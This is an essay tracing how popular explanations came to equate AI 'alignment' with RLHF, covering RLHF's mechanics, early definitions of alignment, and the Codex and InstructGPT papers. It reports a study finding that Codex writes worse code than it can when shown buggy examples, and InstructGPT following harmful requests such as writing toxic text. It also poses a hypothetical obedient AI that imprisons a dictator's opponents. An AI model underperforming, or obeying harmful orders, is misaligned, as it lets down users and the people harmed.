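# How popular explanations of AI came to equate "alignment" with RLHF

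## Alignment, RLHF and four ways of relating them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The online glossary entry *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* lists "Human Feedback Training" and "AI Alignment Training" as other names for the method. Someone who learned the terms there would reasonably think alignment and RLHF were the same thing.

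Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, its users or humanity intend or value, though people disagree about which of these the system should follow. The word refers both to this aim and to the problem of achieving it. RLHF is a training procedure in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns their preferences from the comparisons, and the first model is trained to score well by the second. RLHF might achieve alignment, get only part of the way, or produce something that merely looks like alignment from outside. Evidence could count for or against each of these claims, but a writer who uses the two terms interchangeably cannot state them.

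"Alignment" and "RLHF" became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and bloggers, newsletter writers and journalists began explaining how it worked. RLHF suited those explanations because readers can picture people training a raw machine to behave. Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as a "technical and storytelling tool" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

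### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on web pages, books and code, usually between 5 and 50 trillion tokens and sometimes more, according to Lambert's (2026) lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer anyone. In Lambert's example, the prompt was "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, an assistant model of the same size, answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

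Post-training covers everything developers do to a base model after that first stage, including fine-tuning on examples and RLHF. It is difficult because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, though people can usually recognise one. Lambert imagines a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing; the other describes people building a special rocket, walking around on the moon and coming home safely. Almost any rater would pick the second. Few could state the general rule behind that choice, but RLHF only requires them to choose.

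Most explanations describe OpenAI's version of the procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they turned the base model GPT-3 into a set of models named InstructGPT. According to Lambert, their recipe was standard for a few years, and many people assume that OpenAI made ChatGPT in much the same way.

RLHF begins with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. Engineers call this step supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same training method as the base model, but on some 13,000 prompts with written answers instead of a large slice of the internet. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant, and the remaining steps adjust it.

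Next, the contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yields many comparisons, since four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka works through this arithmetic in his 2023 guide to the method, *LLM Training*, and notes that ranking is also probably less work than writing. Any two of the trained contractors gave the same verdict about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for a task like this.

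The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs a human rater would prefer. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been changed to produce a single number, the reward, for a prompt and answer together, instead of a probability for every possible next token. It can be smaller than the model whose answers it scores. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to train assistants with up to 175 billion.

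Reinforcement learning is the last stage and gives the method its name. The assistant writes a complete answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a model in small steps. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the raters influenced the assistant only through the reward model. Developers can then gather new comparisons on the improved assistant, train a new reward model and repeat this stage.

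### The two formulas

The reward model and the assistant are each trained to optimize a formula, and both formulas are short enough to work through by hand.

Let x be the prompt and y an answer to it, and let r(x, y) be the reward that the reward model gives. Suppose that a rater has seen two answers, chosen one and rejected the other. The reward model assigns to that choice the probability

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

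Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, an even bet. The further the chosen answer's reward rises above the other's, the closer the probability comes to 1. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The logarithm is the natural one, and the minus sign makes the loss a positive number that shrinks as the prediction improves.

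If the chosen answer has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater would make this choice 73 times in 100. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had picked the other answer, the difference would have been −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A wrong prediction produces a larger loss and a larger change to the parameters.

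The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same probability and the same loss. A reward therefore has no natural zero. A larger reward means that raters would probably like that answer better than one with a smaller reward, but it does not show that the answer is good in itself.

The assistant's training uses these rewards in a second formula:

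maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The symbol π stands for the assistant, and π(y | x) is the probability that it responds to prompt x with answer y. The starting model, π₀, is the assistant as it was after supervised fine-tuning, and its parameters stay fixed. E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, which is the average over prompts from the training set and the answers that π generates to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that π generates. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

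A toy case shows the trade-off between reward and divergence. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards again of 1.2 and 0.2, and the starting model gives each half the time. If training changes nothing, the expected reward is 0.70, the divergence is zero and the total is 0.70. If the assistant always gives the better answer, the expected reward rises to 1.20 and the divergence to about 0.69. With β at 0.5, the total is then 0.85. The highest possible total is 0.92, which the assistant reaches by giving the better answer about 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, the penalty hardly matters, and the best policy is to give the better answer almost every time.

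Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty, which holds the assistant back from answers that score well, because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Without the penalty, training the assistant to maximize its score will lead it to produce kinds of text that no rater ever ranked, where a high reward may mean very little.

RLHF therefore increases the approval that raters are predicted to give. This is two steps removed from what people intend or value, because the raters' choices stand in for what users want and the reward model's scores stand in for the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and distinguished these from any broader idea of human values. A different group might have ranked the same answers differently.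 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* listed this problem among the method's fundamental limitations in August 2023.

### What post-training includes in 2026

Chatbot developers in 2026 do not have to follow the InstructGPT recipe, and some skip its best-known part. Lambert's March 2026 lecture outlines what has changed. In 2024 most makers of open models adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Much of the preference feedback now comes from other AI models rather than people. In 2025 the focus moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses the same family of algorithms as RLHF, but the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing the result of a sum with the correct one or running code against its tests.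 By 2026 developers were also training models to act as agents that use software tools over many steps. Lambert says human preferences still play a part but are now "out of the central gaze of the industry".

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers finished training the model with RLVR rather than RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an answer that a program could check, so they didn't need a reward model and could avoid its errors. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says preference tuning is for giving a model "taste" and that people working on reasoning and agents often skip it.

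This complicates any explanation that defines alignment as the final stage of training. In 2023, that definition referred to training on raters' preferences. Mellum 2's final stage is a long series of problems with known answers, and few people would say that this is what they meant by alignment.

### Four uses of the word

Explanations of AI relate the two terms in four main ways, and it helps to have a name for each.

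In a same-thing use, "RLHF" could replace "alignment" without changing the text's meaning. The plainest example is the glossary entry, which gives one term as a synonym for the other. Specialists also use the terms this way in passing. In a lecture that elsewhere treats RLHF as one tool among several, Lambert at one point discusses "this view of alignment (or RLHF)" as a way of teaching a model the right format.

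Some sources treat alignment as a stage in training a chatbot, with RLHF as the main method. Raschka's guide divides the training of a modern model into "Pretraining", "Supervised finetuning" and "Alignment", and explains alignment as RLHF. Slides for a course at UT Austin in autumn 2024 define alignment as a "general class of methods for making LLMs [large language models] produce useful output" and name two main versions, instruction fine-tuning and RLHF. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) has a chapter on alignment between those on prompting and inference, and it includes a long section on RLHF.

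These teachers have the same techniques in mind but disagree about whether alignment or RLHF is the broader term. Xiao and Zhu, like the course in Texas, include supervised fine-tuning in alignment, which makes alignment broader than RLHF. Raschka excludes it from alignment but counts it as the first step of RLHF, so RLHF becomes the broader term.

Tool uses treat RLHF as one means towards alignment, and present alignment as not fully solved. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a tutorial from the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, says the method has let language models "begin to align" with complex human values. The word "begin" implies that more work remains, but not how much or what kind.

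In the wider-problem use, "alignment" refers to a problem that goes beyond fine-tuning present chatbots. The newsletter post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says people coined the term for "the hard technical problem of AI existential safety", that is, the hardest technical part of preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable irreversible loss. On that account, the problem is to build a system that people could safely hand things over to, trusting it not to act against their interests. The meaning of "alignment" does not depend on RLHF, which might or might not contribute to a solution.

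### The substitution test

A reader can tell these uses apart in a text by replacing "alignment" with "RLHF" and checking whether the meaning of the sentence changes. Three invented sentences illustrate this test.

The first example is "The company spent six weeks on alignment, paying people to choose the better of two answers." Replacing "alignment" with "RLHF" would leave the sentence describing the same work, so this is a same-thing use.

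In the sentence "Alignment is the last stage of training, and its main method is RLHF," replacing "alignment" with "RLHF" makes RLHF its own main method, which is an empty claim. The writer evidently used "alignment" to mean a stage that could also contain other methods. This is a training-stage use, in which the two terms are close in meaning. If the sentence ended after "training," the replacement would work, and only the rest of the article could show whether the writer saw any difference between the terms.

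The last example is "RLHF has made chatbots more polite, but alignment remains unsolved." Replacing "alignment" with "RLHF" changes the claim to one that RLHF itself remains unsolved, which is odd because engineers have been using it for years. The original sentence is at least a tool use. Whether it is also a wider-problem use depends on what the writer thinks is still unsolved. If the complaint is that chatbots still make up facts, the sentence is about tuning present products. If the complaint is that nobody knows how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, "alignment" names a problem that better ratings of chatbot answers may never help solve.

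The test applies to wording and cannot show what a writer believes. An engineer who knows the whole history of the term may still label a training stage "alignment" on a diagram to save space. But the test does show what a newcomer could learn from the page, which is what matters for a popular explanation. It is sometimes inconclusive for short texts. For example, "alignment makes chatbots helpful" still makes sense after the exchange, whether the writer meant a method, a stage or an aim.

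## What "alignment" meant before companies applied it to products

Researchers gave "alignment" at least five definitions between 2014 and 2018. Each describes either a property that a machine might have or the study of how to give it that property. None includes a training method, so "RLHF" could not sensibly replace "alignment" in any of them. The definitions differ on whose wishes the machine should serve and whether it is enough for the machine to have good intentions.

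### Russell's value alignment

AI researchers usually took a machine's goal as given and worked on pursuing it better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to this habit. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) pointed out that the goal, which engineers write as a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". In that case, a machine that makes better decisions does more damage. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Russell credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the worry in 1960.

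General readers could already come across the word in 2015. That January, Russell drafted an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. In April he explained his views in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview that introduced him as wanting intelligent machines to "remain aligned with human values".

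By January 2017 the complaint had become a research programme. In a set of conference slides, Russell (2017) proposed that a robot's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that human behaviour is its best source of information about them. One technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would explain someone's behaviour rather than starting from a reward. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner values coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

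Russell thought that domestic robots and self-driving cars would also need a good deal of the human value system, and that engineers would have to solve value alignment even for fairly unintelligent machines. Applying the word "alignment" to a present-day product is therefore consistent with his usage.

### MIRI's "beneficial goals"

On 23 December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, released "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein about machines that did not exist yet. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives the original wording of their definition, which calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Read literally, this means that a chatbot less intelligent than people could be neither aligned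 nor misaligned.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014; given this title in 2016) divides the work into three challenges. These are building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since the first version will contain mistakes. A footnote adds that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" would be a more careful phrase, because nobody should want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

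Soares and Fallenstein also set a high standard of proof. They argued that researchers need a theoretical understanding of why a system meets the three challenges, because only seeming to meet them does not justify confidence. They cited an experiment in which a program that evolves circuit designs had to make an oscillator, a device that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution on a simulated board containing only the features that the experimenters thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing would be too weak a guarantee for a machine smarter than its testers. Human ratings of a model's answers are the kind of evidence they considered insufficient.

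MIRI's second agenda dealt with machine learning, the approach that now dominates AI. In it, Taylor et al. (2016) took Russell's sentence about imperfectly aligned objectives as describing one of the two main technical obstacles. The two lines of work therefore shared a vocabulary even where their methods differed.

### Yudkowsky's whole field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave "alignment" its widest meaning on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defined it as the whole study of how to build advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. The topic included forecasting, such as the debate over how quickly an AI might gain ability after passing certain thresholds. The page dates from 26 March 2015 and Yudkowsky updated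 it until 27 January 2017, so some of the wording may have been added later. The name was not yet settled either. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an essay for the Edge website, used its title as the name for the problem of giving a machine the right values.

Yudkowsky chose "alignment" because it evokes pointing a rocket in a particular direction. He disliked "control problem" because it suggests that the rocket is already heading the wrong way and its builders must wrestle with it. He found "AI safety" too weak, arguing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. By the same reasoning, he denied that the work divides into building an advanced AI and then somehow getting it to produce good outcomes. The training-stage use of "alignment" assumes this division, since developers build a base model first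 and align it afterwards.

### Christiano's two definitions

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop RLHF, defined "alignment" twice within a year. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 to independent researchers and defined "AI alignment" as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". He restricted the money to work on existential risk from AI's unintended and irreversible effects. His suggested projects ranged from training an AI to give its overseer useful information to asking how anyone could define the "right" behaviour for an AI.

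In April 2018 Christiano published a narrower definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He compared such a system to a human assistant who does their best for an employer. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they believe the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because they were trying to do what the employer wanted. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

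Christiano considered the problem of motive urgent and wanted a term for it alone, so that researchers could discuss it separately from problems such as working out what people want or settling philosophical questions. He admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. Researchers now usually call this property intent alignment.

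### An obedient system with a malicious operator

A dictator could order a highly capable AI system to find and imprison everyone who might oppose him, and the system could understand the order, try only to carry it out, and succeed. A system with good motives could also cause harm if it sincerely tried to help a decent government but misjudged a rival's reaction and started a war.

| Definition | The dictator's obedient system | The well-meaning system that starts a war |
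|---|---|---|
| Russell: its objective is to realise human values | Not aligned | Aligned in its objective |
| Soares and Fallenstein: it reliably pursues beneficial goals | Not aligned | Unclear, depending on "reliably" |
| Yudkowsky: running it produces good outcomes | A failure of alignment | A failure of alignment |
| Christiano, 2017: it robustly advances human interests | Not aligned | Not aligned |
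| Christiano, 2018: it tries to do what its operator wants | Aligned | Aligned |

The dictator's system is aligned only under the 2018 definition, although two of the other verdicts are less certain than they seem. Russell's slides model the problem as a game between one human, who knows the values, and one robot, which has to learn them. If the dictator is that human, the robot will learn to serve him. Soares and Fallenstein describe an architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives as one that can "at least be aligned with some end goal". The dictator's system is aligned in that sense, though not with human interests.

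It also matters whether "operator" means the person giving orders or the people who built the machine. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this research, described alignment as creating systems that robustly try to do "what their designers intended". If the designers meant the system to refuse such orders, it goes against their intentions when it obeys the dictator.

*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes separate words for the two halves of the problem. "Aimability" is the ability to make a system do what its creator or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" is choosing the goals that would lead to the best outcomes. It also observes that almost all technical work called alignment is work on aimability, which would explain why researchers with such different definitions could share a field for years without much trouble.

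### Did Christiano narrow the word?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, objected to the 2018 definition soon after it appeared. Dai believed that MIRI had used "alignment" in a broader sense first and that the older meaning should have priority. The evidence included Yudkowsky's Arbital definition and the fact that MIRI had replaced "Friendly AI", a term that included working out what people really value, with "alignment", apparently as a synonym.

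Dai worried about the problems that the narrower meaning left out. An AI that sincerely tries to help might still corrupt its users' values, for instance by giving them power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or by producing wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical arguments. If these count as failures of competence, and alignment is supposed to be the urgent part, then the narrower definition lowers their priority without any argument that they matter less. Also, someone who heard that alignment was the most urgent problem in AI could not tell which problem the speaker meant.

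Christiano thought he had been following MIRI's usage. Until 2017 he wrote about "AI control". Rob Bensinger of MIRI disliked that phrase and suggested "alignment" for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats as a principal-agent problem, the risk that an AI acts on aims different from its developers'. Christiano considered the 2014 definition basically the same as his own, and noted that practically all of MIRI's research fitted the narrow sense. A talk at Google in April 2017 supports his view. Soares (2017), by then MIRI's executive director, described its subject as aligning smarter-than-human AI with "operators' goals".

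Christiano also objected to the broad definition on its merits. People who study AI ethics believe their work will help AI produce good outcomes, and so do many people who simply make AI more capable, so all of them could claim to work on alignment. He thought researchers should define the problem they want to solve, instead of defining "alignment" as whatever matters most and then arguing that their own problem is the one that matters.

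The argument resumed in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the word common. Some people said that "alignment" had originally meant stopping AI from killing everyone. Christiano answered that it had never meant only that. Russell's, MIRI's and Bostrom's formulations were all broader. He rejected the claim that outsiders had corrupted a pure term, and blamed the research community for defining its terms badly and slipping contested claims into its definitions.

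The documents support Dai on the order of events. Christiano at first misdated the Arbital page, but he agreed that its usage was older than his. His claim that MIRI's 2014 definition matched his own is wrong in the dictator's case, because an AI that follows the dictator's order does "what H wants" but does not have "beneficial goals". But he was right that there was no single original meaning, and Soares's talk shows that the narrow sense was in use at MIRI a year before Christiano wrote it down. Dai later conceded that the argument for the broad definition seemed to have lost.

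Intent alignment still differs greatly from RLHF, since raters may like the answers of a system that is not trying to do what anyone wants. But the narrower definition made the word easier to apply to products, because "trying to do what its operator wants" fairly describes a good digital assistant, while "produces good outcomes in the real world" is a much more demanding standard.

### A name for a community

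*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* recounts how people worried about human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable by grouping it with matters like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The phrase then became too general for them, and some turned to "alignment" for the specific problem of a superintelligent system going rogue. A 2021 doctoral thesis by the same author describes "AI alignment" as more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential safety. But "alignment" was losing that specificity by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, from that month, prefers "alignment" to "safety" but expects the word to need replacing soon because it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill".

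*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* sets out Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 argument that alignment and existential risk should be treated as separate subjects. Alignment research typically concerns one AI system and one person, but advanced AI will involve many of both. Many AI systems, each doing what its own user wants, could together cause a catastrophe that no user wanted, just as drivers pollute the air although none of them wants dirty air. Critch added that companies have every reason to solve the problem of one system and one user, because they cannot sell a powerful system that won't do what anybody wants, and solving it is what allows them to release the technology. They have no such incentive to solve the problem of many systems and many users.

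In 2023 another note by a researcher in existential safety separated three common usages of "AI alignment": getting AI systems to do what we want, getting them to try to do what we want, and a new name for AI existential safety and the people who work on it. The note recommends keeping only the second. The first covers most of AI research, and the third implies that nothing besides alignment could reduce the danger. Laws, international agreements, and assurance (ways to tell whether a system is aligned) might also reduce it.

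The note also questions how much intent alignment would help. A moderate improvement might mainly increase the demand for AI. Even perfect intent alignment would not necessarily be safe. If everybody woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon. Other researchers disputed the history in this account, and one doubted that "alignment" had ever been a rebranding. This disagreement was among specialists, who may have been the only people to prefer the word. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* describes encountering that preference only among existential-risk researchers from the rationality community, the online circle that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings.

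### What a general reader could have learned in 2020

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (W. W. Norton, October 2020) brought the word to a wider public. Christian interviewed many of the researchers involved. In his introduction, as reproduced by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, he compares the users of machine learning to the sorcerer's apprentice, who commands a force that obeys him completely and then scrambles to stop it. He describes the alignment problem as how to ensure that models absorb people's norms and values, understand what people mean by their instructions and, "above all, do what we want".

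That definition combines value alignment with intent alignment, and its "we" obscures the dictator's case. It is still broad, and the book is broader. The book begins with machine learning already in use, including COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend and which ProPublica investigated for bias. It then covers the psychology of reward, the design of game-playing systems, and machines that learn by imitation or by inferring what people want. The last part includes moral philosophy and existential risk. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a long interview published the following March, has headings that include curiosity, imitation, inference and uncertainty.

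Someone who learned the term from Christian would have understood it as an open scientific question about nearly all machine learning, from courtroom software to machines more intelligent than people. Nothing in his definition suggests that alignment is the last stage of training a chatbot. The book also had readers in the industry. In 2021 Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, named it among five books that had inspired him that year.

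## How AI companies began to call their models aligned

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were using "aligned" and "misaligned" to describe working language models in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most earlier definitions concerned future machines, so "alignment" was mainly the name of a problem. An adjective is more useful to a company that tests models and wants to report whether a new version behaves better than the last.

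### Codex and the buggy prompts

Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI trained on public code, and a version of it powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. In July 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues) reported that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle mistakes. The paper called this an "alignment failure". Informally, it counted a system as misaligned, rather than just incompetent, if the system is "capable" of a task people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it.

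"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" starts from Christiano's idea of intent alignment. But the paper questions whether a language model has intentions in any clear sense, so it uses conditions that can be tested. It defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, although it could have produced A and could have recognized that the situation called for A. An ability counts even if it is latent, for instance if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring it out.

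To apply this, the team wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems, with errors such as an off-by-one count. They then gave Codex 158 problems, preceded by three correct solutions, three buggy ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The trend with size worried the team most because it suggested that bigger models would be more misaligned.

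The conclusion that Codex was misaligned depends on reasoning as well as on the scores. The bugs may just have confused Codex, in which case it lacked the ability and was not misaligned. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of similar bugs. They also assumed that Codex could easily learn to recognise an instruction to write correct code. They conceded in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties".

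The paper lists RLHF as one of several possible remedies, after removing bad code from the training data, labelling code by quality and fine-tuning on good examples. Chen and colleagues also considered it an open problem how to align models on tasks that human raters find hard, or even how to tell whether a model is aligned. Yet they said a "fully-aligned" code model would write the best code it can, introduce no deliberate bugs and follow instructions. Such a model would be a better programming assistant, which a company could reasonably hope to sell.

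Other writers reused the passage. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) applies it to ChatGPT almost word for word, but drops the quotation marks around "chooses". It also attributes ChatGPT's unhelpful suggestions to next-token prediction, as if OpenAI had not trained the model further.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, defined "aligned" in a way that fits a chatbot. In December of that year, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to call an AI "aligned" if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH). They chose these criteria because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. The criteria are also easy to test, since anyone can ask a chatbot for help with a task or a crime and read the answer.

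They produced this behaviour mainly with a prompt. Two members of the team wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's input. The models then did better on about 200 test comparisons the team had written. The paper also studies models that predict human preferences, a component of RLHF, but it calls assistants "aligned" without making RLHF part of the word's meaning.

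An appendix connects HHH to a more abstract definition of alignment, the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. Askell and colleagues argued that an assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group would probably be highly aligned with that group. The team said they had not built such an assistant, and 200 comparisons cannot establish that an assistant always behaves this way. They also pointed out that no single AI can be fully aligned with two people whose wishes conflict, such as when one wants help with a bomb to use against the other. Whoever deploys an assistant would have to take responsibility for how they define alignment.

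The same paper measures the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a model aligned. With the HHH prompt, the smaller models wrote worse code, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote slightly better code. Measuring the tax requires comparing a "raw" version of a model with an aligned version. Yudkowsky had rejected any such division between building an AI and aligning it.

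### The InstructGPT announcement

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model, GPT-3, responded with similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. OpenAI summed up the problem by saying that "these models aren't aligned with their users", and used RLHF to make them "safer, more helpful, and more aligned".

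The phrase "more aligned" implies that alignment comes in degrees, like speed or accuracy, and that the next release can have more of it. The main evidence was that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI said the extra training took less than 2% of the computing and data used for the base model. The research paper's computing figures for the largest version support this. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, about 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second.) They concluded that spending on alignment was, for the moment, a better way to serve OpenAI's customers than training larger models.

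OpenAI suggested that a small amount of training could have such a large effect because it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This resembles the reasoning about Codex, where misalignment meant that a model had an ability but didn't use it.

The raters had to guess from the prompt what the user had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Most of the test prompts also came from people who were already using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But raters still preferred InstructGPT on prompts written for GPT-3, and raters who had not contributed to its training preferred it too.

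On other measures the results were mixed:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Raters' choice, both models at 175 billion parameters | Preferred 85% of the time |
| The same, with example answers in GPT-3's prompt | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising | 21%, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic language, when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
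| Toxic language, with no such instruction | No advantage |
| Toxic language, when told to be toxic | Much more |
| Two tests of social bias | No significant improvement |
| Sexual or violent content, denigration of protected groups, encouragement of abuse | No significant improvement |

The last row is weaker evidence against InstructGPT than it looks, because both models produced such content equally rarely, which left little room for improvement. The bias result is harder to excuse. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender, and an unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when told to be respectful.

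The toxicity rows show a side effect of obedience. InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even where that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest limitation. They had asked raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, but switched to truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluations because "this is what we really care about". A model that writes better insults on request is more aligned if "aligned" means doing what the operator wants, but less aligned if it means pursuing beneficial goals.

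RLHF also made the model worse at several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI called this decline an "alignment tax", though "RLHF tax" would have described the same measurement. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning reversed much of the decline, but not all of it. OpenAI cared about this because developers are unlikely to adopt a method that makes their models worse, and some might prefer a more capable unaligned model.

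OpenAI wrote that its models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe", since they still made up facts and produced toxic, biased, sexual and violent text. Ouyang and colleagues called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic" and borrowed Anthropic's three criteria for practical purposes. They hoped that RLHF would be a building block for aligning systems more capable than people, but acknowledged that work on current models does not directly address the problems specific to such systems. These statements treat RLHF as a tool for alignment, but a reader who remembered only the phrase "more aligned" and the name of the method could easily equate the two.

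### Fortune's version

In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) covered the release for Fortune the same day. Kahn defined the problem as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what humans want, which gets harder as systems become more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained why the problem mattered to the company's plan to build artificial general intelligence, software that could do most mental work at least as well as people. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that InstructGPT had not completely solved the problem. It still sometimes failed to follow instructions or produced toxic text, and people could misuse its tendency to follow instructions. Kahn also mentioned the weaker scores on academic tests but did not use the term "alignment tax".

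The article therefore kept the wide meaning and the main caveats, but its headline made a larger claim than OpenAI's title, which was only about getting language models to follow instructions. Kahn's headline announced progress on a single, capitalized problem, which the article connects with super-intelligent software. (Fortune updated the page in March 2023, so the original headline may have been different.) Making a text generator more obedient could be progress on that problem, but a headline has no room for the argument needed to show it.

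Kahn wrote that GPT-3 failed to follow requests, made things up, produced racist and sexist text and tended towards violence, then described InstructGPT as progress on "these alignment problems". OpenAI had good evidence of improvement on the first two. On the others, it found a small reduction in toxic language under some conditions, no improvement on the bias tests and no significant change in violent content. Kahn also gave the model's size as 1.5 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion, and didn't mention that InstructGPT also came in a 175-billion-parameter version.

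### From "aligned" to "alignment training"

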